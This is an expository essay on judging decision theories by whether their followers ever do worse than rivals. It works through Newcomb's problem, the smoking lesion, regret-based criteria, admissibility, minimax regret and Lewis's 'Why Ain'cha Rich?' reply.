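# Testing a decision theory by requiring it never to do badly where its rivals succeed

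## What is being demanded, and of which theories

A decision theory is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. When a person does not know whether it will rain, or what somebody else is about to do, a decision theory sorts the things she could do into those that would be rational for her and those that would not. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have developed many conflicting decision theories. One way to choose among them is to compare how well their followers do. Some writers hold that if people who follow one theory do badly in a problem where people who follow another do well, that counts against the first theory, and perhaps rules it out.

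Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, states a strict form of the demand, under which someone who follows the theory must end up at least as well off as any other agent in every "fair" decision problem. The word "fair" excludes problems in which somebody simply punishes people for the theory they hold. Skalse does not endorse the demand and argues that no theory can meet it.

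Maximin, which tells a person to pick the option whose worst possible outcome is best, is often accused of failing this test. Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, gives a simple example. Before a match involving the tennis player Paolini, one bookmaker offers you a £1 bet that pays £3 if she wins, and another offers you a £1 bet that pays £3 if she loses. Either bet on its own could cost you £1, while declining costs nothing, so if you follow Maximin you decline both and gain nothing. Had you taken both, you would have paid £2 and collected £3 whatever the result. Someone who thinks Paolini is as likely to win as to lose, and who maximises her expected winnings, takes both bets and is certain to finish £1 ahead.

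### Decision problems and decision theories

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) defines a decision problem as a set of options and a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. Each option has a utility in each state, a number measuring how much the agent values having chosen that option in that state. In the choice whether to take a raincoat, the states are rain and no rain. If it rains, taking the coat might have utility 3 and leaving it at home utility −1.

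On this account, a decision theory is a function that takes a decision problem and, usually, some of the agent's attitudes, and returns the set of options that are rationally permissible for her. The attitudes are her credences (her degrees of confidence in the various states, expressed as probabilities) and perhaps her attitude to risk. More than one option may be permissible. The utilities come from the agent, and the theory covers only how she should pursue her aims, not whether those aims are good.

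The best-known theory is expected utility theory. For an option *o*, states s₁ to sₙ and a credence function *P*, the expected utility is

EU(*o*) = P(s₁) × *o*(s₁) + … + P(sₙ) × *o*(sₙ),

where *o*(s₁) is the utility of *o* in state s₁, and so on. An option is impermissible if some other available option has a higher expected utility.

Pettigrew illustrates the formula with a patient who has one of two illnesses. Her doctor cannot tell which, and the patient is 40% confident that it is Illness 1 and 60% that it is Illness 2. Her present condition has utility 3. Medicine 1 would almost cure Illness 1 and do nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 would make Illness 1 worse and cure Illness 2.

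| | Illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Illness 2 (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

The expected utility of Medicine 1 is (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4. For Medicine 2 it is (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6, so she should take Medicine 2. If her credence in Illness 1 rose above about 44%, she should take Medicine 1 instead. A follower of Maximin would take Medicine 1 whatever the credences, because its worst outcome is 3 and Medicine 2's is 0.

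If the illness turns out to be Illness 1, the patient who maximised expected utility ends at 0 and the one who followed Maximin ends at 9. Hardly anyone would call this a failure of expected utility theory, since a sensible gamble can go wrong. The two tennis bets give a stronger reason to object to Maximin, because the person who follows it does worse whoever wins the match.

### Three ways of reading "if"

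Maximin and expected utility theory disagree about how an agent should use her utilities and credences. Much of the argument about winning and losing is instead between theories that all tell her to maximise expected utility but disagree about which probabilities she should use to calculate it.

The formula as it stands assumes that the states do not depend on the choice. When they do, it can mislead people. Suppose a student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repairs the calculation by letting the probability of each state vary with the option. Say the student is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he does not, and that his utilities are 1 for studying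 and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6.

So the formula needs the probability of a state *if* the agent takes the option, rather than the plain probability of that state. This "if" has a different meaning in each of evidential, causal and functional decision theory.

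Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, which is how confident the agent would be in the state if she learned that she had taken the option. Any correlation between act and state affects this probability, whatever its cause. An agent following EDT therefore picks the option that would be the best news about how things will turn out if she learned she had chosen it. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic statement in 1965.

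According to causal decision theory (CDT), a person choosing an act should consider its effects and disregard what it merely indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, but it does not cause the next to land heads. CDT's calculations therefore give anything the act cannot influence the same probability under every option. Robert Stalnaker suggested a version of the theory in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. There are now several formulations, which agree in the cases that matter here.

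Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) ask the agent to think of her decision procedure as a mathematical function and to choose as if she were settling its output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Two calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent and an accurate model of her will likewise give the same answer, and that she should reason accordingly. She ignores other kinds of correlation, as a causal decision theorist would. They admit that nobody yet has a satisfactory general method for working out what depends on the output of a decision procedure, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

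The three readings give the same result in everyday choices. The student's studying is correlated with passing only because it helps cause passing, so he should study according to all three theories. Separating the theories requires a case in which an act is correlated with a good state that it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the standard case in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted she would one-box. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has now left. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as she can get.

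| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that in Nozick's version both boxes are opaque and the predictor's reliability has no number, only "enormous confidence". The 99% figure comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who also treat dollars as units of utility, so the sums below are both expected winnings and expected utilities.

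An agent following EDT asks what each choice would tell her about box B. If she takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, box B is only 1% likely to be full, and the expected value is (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000, so she takes only box B. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their discussion of EDT, but their probabilities give $990,000.) With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable.

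An agent following CDT reasons that the money is already in box B or it isn't, so her choice cannot change *p*, her credence that the box is full. She therefore uses the same *p* to evaluate both options. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 × *p* plus $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which comes to $1,000,000 × *p* plus $1,000. Two-boxing is thus better by exactly $1,000 for any value of *p*. The table shows the same thing without probabilities, because the lower figure in each column is $1,000 larger than the upper one. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

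An agent following FDT calculates the same expected payoffs as an agent following evidential decision theory, but by different reasoning. She supposes that her decision procedure returns "one box". Since the predictor was in effect working out what that procedure returns, box B is then 99% likely to be full, and her expected payoff is $990,000. If she supposes that the procedure returns "both boxes", her expected payoff is only $11,000, so she takes one box.

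The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so followers of EDT and FDT will usually find a million dollars in box B, while followers of CDT will usually find it empty. Measured by money, CDT does badly where two rivals do well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists CDT's verdict in this problem as the most common objection to the theory.

The same kind of problem can arise without such a predictor, which nobody will ever meet. Two people in separate rooms must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the two are psychological twins who know that they reason alike, each one's choice is related to the other's as the choice of boxes is related to the prediction. Twins who follow CDT both defect, and so do worse than twins who follow EDT or FDT, who cooperate.

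EDT has its own bad case, the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. A follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. She gives up something worth $1,000 to her without improving her chances of survival. Followers of CDT smoke. So do followers of FDT, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model anyone's decision procedure. Some defenders of EDT have refined it so that its followers smoke, but the refinements Yudkowsky and Soares mention also make its followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

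If these results hold, neither of the two established theories meets the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a person could in principle do better than either by switching between them at the right moments, and offer FDT as a single rule that gets the better result in each case.

### "Rational agents should WIN"

Years before that paper, Yudkowsky stated the demand in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*: "Rational agents should WIN." Winning means getting what you care about, which can include other people's happiness or what happens a million years from now, so the demand doesn't require selfishness. He rejected the idea that a choice might be the reasonable one and yet predictably lose. He proposed reversing the usual order of inquiry by first finding out which agents end up with the most and what sort of agents they are, and only then deciding what to call reasonable. He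 would give up even Bayesian reasoning, his own approach, if it systematically earned less than some alternative on some problem purely because of the decisions it led to.

The two-boxer answers that it is not her fault if the predictor rewards people with irrational dispositions, and that by the time she chooses, she can no longer do anything about it. Whether one-boxers' wealth shows anything about the rationality of one-boxing is a separate dispute.

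### Judging theories by their fruits

In a 2023 paper, Pettigrew lists the methods available for deciding between decision theories and uses the list to give a reason for settling a question about rationality by counting winnings.

One way to argue for a decision theory is to show that it agrees with intuitions about what it is rational to do in particular cases. The Allais preferences are a well-known example. When offered certain pairs of gambles, many people prefer a sure gain in one pair and the riskier gamble in the other, and no assignment of utilities can reconcile these preferences with expected utility theory. Many of them find the combination sensible, which supports theories that allow it, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory.

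Other arguments appeal to intuitions about general principles. Expected utility theory satisfies the Independence Axiom, according to which a preference between two gambles should stay the same after mixing each with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Buchak's theory violates this axiom, and people who find the axiom compelling count this in favor of expected utility theory.

Pettigrew says that these two methods easily end in stalemate. If one philosopher feels more strongly about the Allais preferences and another about the axiom, neither has anything further to appeal to. The history of Newcomb's problem supports this. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes Nozick's report that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split nearly evenly over what it was, with many thinking the other half silly. When Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in *Scientific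 American* in 1973, his correspondents favoured one-boxing by five to two. Intuitions about principles have not settled the question either. Two-boxers can cite dominance, one-boxers can cite expected utility with conditional probabilities, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* finds no consensus in sight after more than fifty years.

Pettigrew's remaining method is to judge decision theories by their results. A decision theory is an account of how to choose means to one's ends. Pettigrew hopes all parties can agree that we adopt such a theory to get as much of what we want as we can, and can then ask how well each theory serves that purpose. But judging anything as a means, including a decision theory, requires some account of rational choice. Pettigrew responds to this problem by checking whether each theory would recommend itself.

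The demand that a theory's followers never do badly where others succeed belongs with these arguments from results. The case against Maximin shows how easily it can be confused with another argument of that kind. Pettigrew classes that case as an exploitability argument, in which a series of choices leaves the theory's follower worse off for certain than some other series she could have chosen. An exploitability argument compares what she did with what she could have done, while the demand compares her with someone who follows a different theory. In the tennis example the two comparisons agree, since the bets that would have made the follower of Maximin richer were open to her all along. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer who finds box B empty has $1,000 and her only other choice would have left her with nothing.

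## Stating the demand as a minimum requirement or as a ranking

The demand that a theory's followers never do badly where others succeed leaves open how large a shortfall counts as doing badly. It also leaves open whether a theory fails the demand only if a single rival does better in every case, or also if different rivals do better in different cases.

Let V(T, p) be the score of theory T in decision problem p, for example the expected winnings of a person who follows T in p. Philosophers disagree about what V should measure, but the definitions below work for any choice. Let the pool be the set of theories under comparison, including T itself. The regret of T in p is the best score that any theory in the pool gets in p, minus T's own score:

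regret(T, p) = (highest V(T′, p) for any T′ in the pool) − V(T, p).

Regret in this sense is a number that is zero when nothing in the pool outscores T in p, and positive otherwise.

### Four versions

With this notation the demand on T can take at least four forms:

- Zero regret: regret(T, p) = 0 in every problem p.
- Bounded regret: regret(T, p) never exceeds some tolerance chosen in advance.
- Non-dominance: no single theory in the pool scores at least as well as T in every problem and better in some.
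- Minimax regret: T's worst regret, meaning its largest regret in any problem, is as low as that of any theory in the pool.

The strict demand that Skalse states and then attacks is zero regret with a pool that includes every other agent. A theory with zero regret also meets the other three conditions, but meeting one of them doesn't guarantee zero regret. Neither bounded regret nor non-dominance implies the other. A theory that earns a penny less than the same rival in every problem has tiny regrets but is dominated. If it instead earns a penny more than its only rival in one problem and a million pounds less in all the others, it is not dominated, but its regrets are enormous.

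Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem show that the versions can give different results for real theories. If V is expected winnings, including whatever the predictor has put in box B, then CDT's regret in Newcomb's problem is $979,000 ($990,000 minus $11,000), and EDT's regret in the smoking lesion problem is the $1,000 that smoking is worth.

| | Regret in Newcomb's problem | Regret in the smoking lesion problem | Worst regret |
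|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $979,000 | $0 | $979,000 |
| EDT | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the pool contains only CDT and EDT, the regrets stay the same. Each theory does better in one of the two problems, so neither has zero regret in both and neither dominates the other. With a tolerance of $1,000, EDT passes and CDT fails. If FDT is added to the pool, it dominates both, at least over these two problems.

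The regret figures also depend on the stakes. Suppose smoking were worth $1,000,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000,000, both a thousand times more than before. Because both amounts grow by the same factor, a follower of EDT still abstains, but her regret is now $1,000,000. That is more than CDT's worst regret, so CDT moves above EDT in the ranking, although no theory's advice has changed. Raising the stakes enough can push any positive regret of a theory like EDT past any fixed tolerance. If the test allows stakes of any size, bounded regret is therefore hardly easier to satisfy than zero regret.

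### Ruling theories out and putting them in order

Zero regret, bounded regret and non-dominance are tests that a theory either passes or fails. Someone who thinks the correct theory must pass a given test can reject every theory that fails it. Worst regret instead gives each theory a number, which ranks the whole pool. A low rank is not a reason to reject a theory without the further premise that only the top-ranked theory could be correct. That premise is strong, because some theory ranks top even in a pool of bad ones.

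Passing a necessary condition does not prove a theory correct. CDT and EDT both pass non-dominance when they are the only theories in the pool, yet they give opposite advice in Newcomb's problem, so they cannot both be right. Even if only one theory passed, it could still be wrong, because the correct theory might not be in the pool or the theory that passed might fail in a problem nobody has tried yet.

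Failure can also be uninformative, because it may not show which theory to adopt instead. A theory fails non-dominance because a specific rival is better overall. But a theory can fail zero regret because one rival beats it in one problem and a different rival beats it in another, even if each rival does badly in some other problem.

### How an absurd rival can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how much can depend on the pool of theories. It has two problems and, to begin with, three theories. A scores 10 in the first problem and 0 in the second, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 6 in both. The best score in each problem is 10, so A and B each have a regret of 10 in one problem, and C has a regret of 4 in both. No theory has zero regret in both problems, and none dominates another. C has the lowest maximum regret.

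Now add a theory D that scores 20 in the first problem and −100 in the second.

| | Score in problem 1 | Score in problem 2 | Worst regret without D | Worst regret with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| D | 20 | −100 | – | 110 |

D raises the best score in the first problem from 10 to 20, so regret there rises from 4 to 14 for C and from 0 to 10 for A. A's worst regret stays at 10, because A already had a regret of 10 in the second problem. A now ranks above C, even though nothing about A or C has changed and nobody would adopt D, whose worst regret is 110.

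Of the four versions, only minimax regret allows this kind of reversal. Under the other three, adding a rival can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. With a tolerance of 10, for example, all three original theories pass before D is added, and only A passes afterwards. Whether A dominates C depends only on the scores of A and C.

One remedy is to keep absurd theories out of the pool, but it is hard to say which theories are absurd. Non-dominance does not exclude D, because no other theory scores 20 in the first problem. One could remove the theory with the highest worst regret and recalculate, which eliminates D and returns C to the top, but that procedure would also need a defence. Excluding D just because nobody would adopt it relies on a prior judgement about which theories are reasonable, and the test was supposed to help us make that judgement.

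At the other extreme, one could admit every possible rule for choosing. The pool would then include a patchwork rule that copies A in the first problem and B in the second. If its follower gets what a follower of the copied rule would get in each problem, she scores 10 in both, and the patchwork rule dominates A, B and C. She might score less, though, because someone who predicts or inspects how people decide might treat her differently from a real follower of A. Skalse argues that in some fair problems no rule can have zero regret.

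### Admissibility and the complete class theorem

Statisticians have long used non-dominance, which they call admissibility, to compare methods of drawing conclusions from data. Rougier (2015) sets out the standard account in *Statistical Decision Theory*. A decision rule tells the statistician what to do for each set of data she might observe. The rule's risk at each possible value of the unknown quantity she is studying is the loss she should expect from using the rule if that value is the true one. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher for any value and lower for at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

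Admissibility is a modest requirement, because a rule can ignore the data entirely and still meet it. Suppose a statistician has 16 measurements and wants to estimate a true value θ. Zheng (2022), in *STA7346*, a set of lecture notes, compares two ways of doing this, with squared error as the loss. If she takes the average of the measurements, her expected loss is 1/16 whatever θ is. If she ignores the measurements and always guesses 0, her loss is θ², which is smaller than 1/16 whenever θ is between −1/4 and 1/4. The average therefore does not dominate the constant guess. No other rule does either, because the constant guess has zero loss at θ = 0, and a rule can match that only by always guessing 0 too. The constant guess is therefore admissible.

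Abraham Wald's complete class theorem describes the rules that pass. A Bayes rule minimises expected loss, given a probability for each possible value of the unknown quantity. In Rougier's version, which assumes finite sets of possible data, actions and values, a rule is admissible if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some assignment that gives every value a probability above zero.

When the assignment is applied to theories, with problems in place of unknown values, it becomes a set of weights on the problems. Let *w* be the weight on the first problem in the invented example and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. The weighted scores are 10*w* for A, 10 − 10*w* for B, 6 for C and 120*w* − 100 for D. B scores highest when *w* is below 0.4, C between 0.4 and 0.6, A between 0.6 and about 0.91, and D above that. Each theory is therefore best under some weights, and D would suit a person who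 was nearly certain to meet only the first problem. For any given weights, A and C keep their order whether or not D is included.

One half of the theorem has a short proof that carries over easily. If T has the best weighted score and every problem has some weight, then no rival can dominate T, because a rival that was never worse and sometimes better would have a higher weighted score. The other half, that every admissible rule is best for some weights, requires rules that mix other rules at random. *Complete Class*, an essay on the theorem, shows why with an example of three actions and two possible worlds. The first action is worth 2 in both worlds, the second is worth 1 in one world and 10 in the other, and the third is worth 10 and 1. Neither the second nor the third dominates the first, yet no probabilities make the first the best choice. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the second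 and third is worth 5.5 on average in either world, so this mixed rule dominates the first action.

A statistician can always toss such a coin. But if someone tosses one to decide whether to follow CDT or EDT, she may face a predictor who leaves box B empty for anyone who decides at random. Her expected winnings are then not the average of what the two theories earn, so the second half of the theorem no longer applies.

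*Complete Class* argues that the theorem justifies expected utility theory better than exploitability arguments do, because it shows an irrational person an alternative that would serve her better in every possible world. Even if this is right, the theorem does not help us choose between CDT, EDT and FDT, since followers of all three maximise expected utility.

Rougier also warns that an admissible rule does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one. A statistician may know that some rule dominates hers without knowing which, and she can reasonably keep using hers until she finds out. Maximum likelihood remains the most widely used estimation method in applied statistics, even though Charles Stein showed that it is inadmissible for certain problems that involve estimating several averages at once.

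Sometimes the test excludes nothing. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) considers a government that must decide whether to adopt a policy, using estimates of its effect in other countries. For some results abroad, the effect at home could be either good or bad, and more data from abroad would not settle which. If one rule recommends the policy more often than another in such a case, it does better if the effect at home is good and worse if it is bad. So one rule can dominate another only if both recommend the policy equally often in every such case. The paper proves that, with normally distributed estimates, two such rules must be identical, so every rule is admissible, however strange.

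If a test of decision theories pairs every problem that rewards a choice with a mirror-image problem that punishes it, no theory will dominate any other. Requiring that a theory not be dominated therefore excludes theories only when the selection of problems is somewhat one-sided.

### Savage's minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the minimax regret rule in 1951 for choosing between options when one cannot assign probabilities to the states of the world. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) gives a worked example with three actions and three states. The numbers in brackets are the regrets, which show how far each payoff falls short of the best payoff in its column.

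| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | $10 (0) | $10 (20) | $2 (5) | 20 |
| Action 2 | $1 (9) | $30 (0) | $1 (6) | 9 |
| Action 3 | $4 (6) | $18 (12) | $7 (0) | 12 |

Savage's rule selects Action 2, whose worst regret is only 9. Maximin would select Action 3, which never pays less than $4. A follower of Savage's rule prefers Action 2 because in State 2 she would miss out on $20 by taking Action 1, or $12 by taking Action 3.

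Minimax regret has one clear advantage over maximin. Stoye (2011, *Theory and Decision*) derived both rules from axioms and found that minimax regret satisfies the Independence Axiom but maximin violates it. Buchak's theory also violates this axiom.

The rule breaks a principle of choice under ignorance that Milnor called Row Adjunction in *Games Against Nature* (1951), his axiomatic study of such rules. As TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) explain, the principle allows a method that has selected one row of a table to switch to a newly added row, but not to any other row. In the invented example, adding D moved the top place from C to A.

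A person choosing between options has some reply to this objection. If she could have taken D, she could have had 20, and it makes sense for her to care about missing it. That reply is much weaker for theories, because the pool of theories depends on what philosophers happen to have thought of. It would be odd if A became a better account of rational choice than C because somebody had published D.

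Savage also measures regret in each state against the best payoff available to a chooser who knew the state, whereas a theory is measured against what some rival's followers actually achieve. In Newcomb's problem, the best conceivable result is $1,001,000, which an agent gets by taking both boxes when the predictor expected her to take one. Followers of EDT and FDT average less than that, so measured against that result they would have regrets as well. Bonanno also ties regret to what the chooser later finds out. If she learns only her own payoff, she may never discover that another action would have paid more, and on his revised version of the rule she should take Action 1 instead. This complication does not arise for a philosopher comparing theories, who can see the whole table.

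Minimax regret can also fail to rank a theory above one that it dominates. Suppose that D is absent and a theory C+ scores 6 in the first problem and 7 in the second. C+ dominates C, but both have a worst regret of 4, so they tie. Breaking ties in favour of the dominating theory could fix this. The conflict with Row Adjunction is more serious, because the other rankings that avoid it have drawbacks of their own.

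Taking a plain average of the scores, for instance, keeps A and C in the same order whatever joins the pool. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that equal weighting depends on how one divides up the states. If one option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another is worth 1 and 7, the first option has the higher average, 5 against 4. Splitting the second state into two duplicates changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the order. The same would happen to theories if someone counted Newcomb's problem with a gold coin and Newcomb's problem with a banknote as two problems.

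Gustafsson goes on to prove that no ranking can avoid all the defects at once. His proof concerns options and states, but it uses only the numbers, so theories and problems can take their place:

1. Theory X scores 2 and 1 in two problems, and theory Y scores 1 and 2. If neither problem matters more, the two theories tie.
2. Split the second problem into two duplicates. X now scores 2, 1, 1 and Y scores 1, 2, 2. If duplicates make no difference, they still tie.
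3. Add a theory Z that scores 2, 2, 1. If new rivals do not disturb the order of old ones, X and Y still tie.
4. Compare Y with Z alone. Their scores are the same except that the first and third problems have changed places, so Y and Z tie, and they still tie with X back in the pool.
5. X therefore ties with Z. But Z dominates X.

Anyone who wants a ranking must give up one of the assumptions. When ranking theories, the most natural one to drop is the assumption that no problem matters more than another. One would then weight problems by how likely people are to face them, or by how much they reveal, and have to defend those weights.

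### The competitive ratio

One can also compare a score with the best score by dividing rather than subtracting. Computer scientists do this to judge online algorithms, which have to act before they have received all their input. A skier who does not know how long her holiday will last faces a similar problem. She can rent skis for £1 a day or buy them for £10. She cannot be sure of paying the lowest possible cost, but if she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, she will pay at most 1.9 times that cost, because the worst case is spending £19 when £10 would have been enough.

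Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, define the ratio for choices in general. For each action, they divide the best utility available in each state by the action's own utility in that state, and take the largest result. The criterion selects the action for which this number is smallest. They give a table in which four criteria each select a different action. The fourth criterion, maximax, selects the action with the highest possible payoff.

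| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst regret | Worst ratio | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 60 | 10 | 11 | 2.1 | minimax regret |
| Action 2 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 1.75 | competitive ratio |
| Action 3 | 30 | 21 | 40 | 2.33 | maximin |
| Action 4 | 70 | 1 | 20 | 21 | maximax |

An advantage of using the ratio to test theories is that raising the stakes does not change it. CDT's ratio in Newcomb's problem is 90, and it stays at 90 if every prize is a thousand times larger. The ratio's weakness is that it works only when scores are above zero, as Brafman and Tennenholtz assume they are. In the invented example, A scores 0 in the second problem, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by 0.

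Adding a constant to every score would get rid of zeros and negative numbers, but it can also change the verdict. If one adds 100 to every entry in Brafman and Tennenholtz's table, the worst ratio falls to 1.1 for Action 1 but only to about 1.21 for Action 2, so the criterion now selects Action 1. Regrets would not change. Utility has no natural zero in standard expected utility theory, so anyone who applies the ratio to theories has to say what a score of zero means, for example that the follower ends up no better off than before she chose.

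These criteria are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if maximin can produce a pattern of preferences from one set of utilities, minimax regret and the competitive ratio can each produce the same pattern from some other set. A philosopher who is free to adjust V can therefore get the same rankings of theories from any of the three, so there is little point in arguing about which criterion to use until the parties have agreed on V.

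All three also share a property that Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, call closure under unions. If one option is better than another given one set of possible states, and also given a second set, it is better given both sets together. In their example, Alex likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes every other kind. Suppose he would eat an unmarked bar if he knew it was either Swiss or French, and likewise for Swiss and any other single country. Closure under unions then requires him to eat it however many other countries it might come from, so the number of states in which he would be sorry makes no difference.

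Ranking theories by worst regret also ignores how often each theory loses. Suppose one theory loses to its only rival by 11 in a single problem and beats it by 10 in each of ninety-nine others. The rival ranks higher, because its worst regret is 10 and the first theory's is 11.

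## Deciding whether two agents' winnings can be compared

CDT's regret of $979,000 in Newcomb's problem is the gap between what one-boxers and two-boxers win on average. The gap counts against CDT only if comparing the two groups is fair, which two-boxers deny.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers about their smaller winnings by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The argument behind the taunt, assuming a predictor who is right 99% of the time, is as follows.

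1. People who one-box win $990,000 on average.
2. People who two-box win $11,000 on average.
3. So one-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. A person facing the problem knows this before she chooses.
5. So it is irrational for her to two-box.

Since followers of CDT two-box, the conclusion counts against CDT as well.

Nobody disputes the first four steps, given the description of the problem. The fourth step is there to rule out luck. A lottery winner is richer than people who bought no ticket, but she couldn't have known she would win, so her wealth doesn't show that buying the ticket was sensible. Two-boxers reject the step from 4 to 5.

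The best-known reply comes from Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis, a two-boxer, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. No million was available when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He took from Gibbard and Harper the moral that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will be rich.

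Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defence and argues that many philosophers are not entitled to it. In a Frankfurt case, a bystander would force a person to act in a certain way if she were about to choose differently, but never has to step in. Advocates of these cases typically claim that the bystander deprives her of the opportunity to do anything else. According to Ahmed, anyone who accepts this claim cannot also use the opportunity defence. The argument does not apply to two-boxers who reject the claim.

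### A condition for a fair comparison

Lewis is right that average winnings can mislead. Suppose a hundred black-haired people and a hundred blonde people each choose between two buttons, labelled "black" and "blonde". Everyone knows their own hair colour. A black-haired person gets $1,000,000 for pressing "black", a blonde person gets $100 for pressing "blonde", and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. In each group, ninety-nine people press the button that matches their hair.

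Those who pressed "black" then have $990,000 on average, and those who pressed "blonde" have $99. But the blonde people who pressed "blonde" made no mistake, since the other button would have paid them nothing. The people who pressed "black" are richer because most of them had black hair.

Both sides of the dispute could accept a condition that excludes such comparisons. We can judge how rational people's decisions were by comparing their winnings only if their circumstances are the same except for what they decide and whatever their decisions make a difference to. The comparison between the two groups of button-pressers is unfair because they differ in hair colour, and pressing a button makes no difference to that.

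How the condition applies to Newcomb's problem depends on what "makes a difference" means. On a causal reading, a person makes a difference only to what she can influence. She cannot influence what is in box B, so one may compare one-boxers only with two-boxers whose box B had the same contents. On an evidential reading, she makes a difference to whatever her decision is evidence for. Her choice is strong evidence about what is in box B, so one may compare all one-boxers with all two-boxers, whatever their boxes contained.

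| People compared | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose box B was full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Those whose box B was empty | $0 | $1,000 | two-boxers, by $1,000 |
| Everyone | $990,000 | $11,000 | one-boxers, by $979,000 |

The first two rows give the causal comparison, and the last row gives the evidential one. The two comparisons agree in the hair-colour case because someone who already knows her hair colour learns nothing about it from which button she presses.

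Each theory's regret therefore depends on which comparisons are fair. If only the causal comparison is fair, CDT has no regret in Newcomb's problem, and EDT and FDT each have a regret of $1,000.

To use the taunt against CDT, a one-boxer has to reject the causal reading. But CDT is more or less the view that a rational person attends to the causal difference her act makes, so the one-boxer has already assumed that CDT is false. A two-boxer can argue circularly too. She may say that rational people do what will make a difference for the better, that making a difference means causing, and that CDT is therefore right. A one-boxer would dispute the second premise.

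### Lewis's standoff

Lewis reached a similar verdict with a different argument. He asked whether one-boxers must at least accept his claim that a good enough predictor could ensure that rational people end up poor, and he concluded, with regret, that they need not.

His proof supposes that the predictor changes his policy, and now leaves the million if and only if he predicts that a person will make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. The person knows this policy and trusts the predictions. Let *d* be how much more likely the million is if the person one-boxes than if they two-box. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, EDT rates one-boxing as better if *d* is over 0.001 and worse if *d* is under 0.001.

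- If *d* is above 0.001, two-boxing is the irrational choice, so the predictor rewards two-boxers. But then the million is much less likely if she one-boxes, and *d* is close to −1.
- If *d* is below 0.001, one-boxing is the irrational choice, so the predictor rewards one-boxers, and *d* is close to 1.
- If *d* is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million, and *d* is 0.

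All three cases are contradictory, so no predictor could carry out this policy. A follower of EDT can never be confident, while she is choosing, that the choice she regards as irrational goes with riches, because she would then regard it as rational.

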